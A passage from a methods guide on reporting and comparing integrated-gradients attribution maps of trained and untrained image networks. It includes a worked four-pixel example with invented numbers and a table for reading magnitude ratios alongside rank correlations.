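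The norm here is the square root of the sum of squares, so it grows with the number of pixels, $n$. This doesn't affect comparisons between two networks on the same image. For images of different sizes, the root second moment is better because it divides the norm by $\sqrt{n}$.

For integrated gradients, the report should also include the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the output. Researchers often give this gap as a percentage. Lucatelli and colleagues report that four integration steps, their tool's default, recovered a median of 96% of the change for the forecasts with the largest errors. Percentages are unhelpful when an untrained network's output barely changes. A gap of 0.0005 logits is 0.04% of a change of 1.4 logits but 36% of a change of 0.0014, so the report should give the absolute gap too.

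Researchers can also publish the raw arrays. At 32-bit precision, a 224-by-224 map takes about 200 kilobytes, and anyone who has it can apply any scale they prefer.

### The four-pixel example in full

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the four-pixel maps are integrated gradients of a two-class model's single logit, with a black baseline, one colour channel and exact integration. The analyst keeps the signs and divides each displayed map by its own largest absolute value. The comparison uses 19 untrained networks, including A and B, all with He initialisation and no batch normalisation.

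| | Trained | Untrained A | Untrained B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attributions | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.0008, 0.0004, 0.0002, 0 | 0, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0008 |
| Test accuracy | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| Logit for the image | 1.5 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Logit for the baseline | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.0008 | 0 and 0.0008 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.4 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
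| Norm | 0.917 | 0.000917 | 0.000917 |
| Trained norm divided by this norm | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Signed rank correlation with trained map | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Absolute rank correlation with trained map | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The signed and absolute correlations agree because no attribution is negative. If the norm across all 19 untrained networks has a median of 0.000917 and ranges from 0.0004 to 0.0021, the trained-to-untrained ratio ranges from about 440 to about 2,300. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 1,000 alone.

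A and B lead to opposite conclusions about the pattern, so the analyst needs the other seeds. The next table lists the pixel order of each network's map and the map's average rank correlation with those of the other 19 networks, including the trained one.

| Networks | Pixels, strongest first | Average correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.83 |
| 12 untrained, including A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.83 |
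| 6 untrained | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.77 |
| 1 untrained (B) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −0.94 |

All 19 untrained networks have an average no higher than the trained network's, so the probability is $(19+1)/(19+1) = 1$. The trained network's pixel order is the most common one among untrained networks on this image. An analyst who had drawn only B would have concluded that training reversed the map.

The trained model classifies far better than a typical untrained model, and its logit moves a thousand times further. But the order of the pixels is no evidence that training made the first pixel the brightest.

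With different seeds, the same trained map could support the opposite conclusion. If all 19 untrained networks had B's order, the trained network's average would be −1 and each untrained network's average would be 0.89. The probability would then be 1/20, or 0.05, even though the ratio of norms would be the same.

### Reading magnitude and pattern together

In the table below, similarity is "typical" if the trained map resembles the untrained maps about as much as they resemble one another, and "unusually low" if it resembles them clearly less.

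| Trained norm divided by untrained norm | Correlation with untrained maps | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Typical | The pattern gives no sign of learning. The difference in size may come from training or from the scale of the random weights. |
| Large | Unusually low | The pattern differs beyond chance. This, and not the ratio, is the evidence of learned structure. |
| Near 1 | Typical | The maps don't separate the models. The method may ignore the weights, or the image may leave little room for different maps. |
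| Near 1 | Unusually low | Training changed where the attributions fall but not their overall size. |
| Far below 1 | Either | The untrained network has the larger attributions. Its initialisation and normalisation statistics need checking, as does a saturated probability. |

When a large ratio comes with a high correlation, repeating the comparison with a different initial scale is a quick check. If the ratio falls from 1,000 to 2 while the correlations barely change, the gap came mostly from the scale chosen for the random weights.

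In the opposite case, the ratio is small and the correlation is low. For example, the trained norm might be 1.2 times the untrained norm, with a rank correlation of 0.05 where untrained networks typically reach 0.7 with one another. This method could fail a test like the one in *LAYER*, which checks for a large drop in magnitude, even though its maps changed almost completely. Per-image normalisation does little harm here because the magnitudes were already similar.

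If the untrained maps are also unrelated to one another, noise could explain a low correlation, so the analyst has to check whether several trained networks produce similar maps. If the signed and absolute correlations differ, as they did for model C, some attributions have changed sign but not size.
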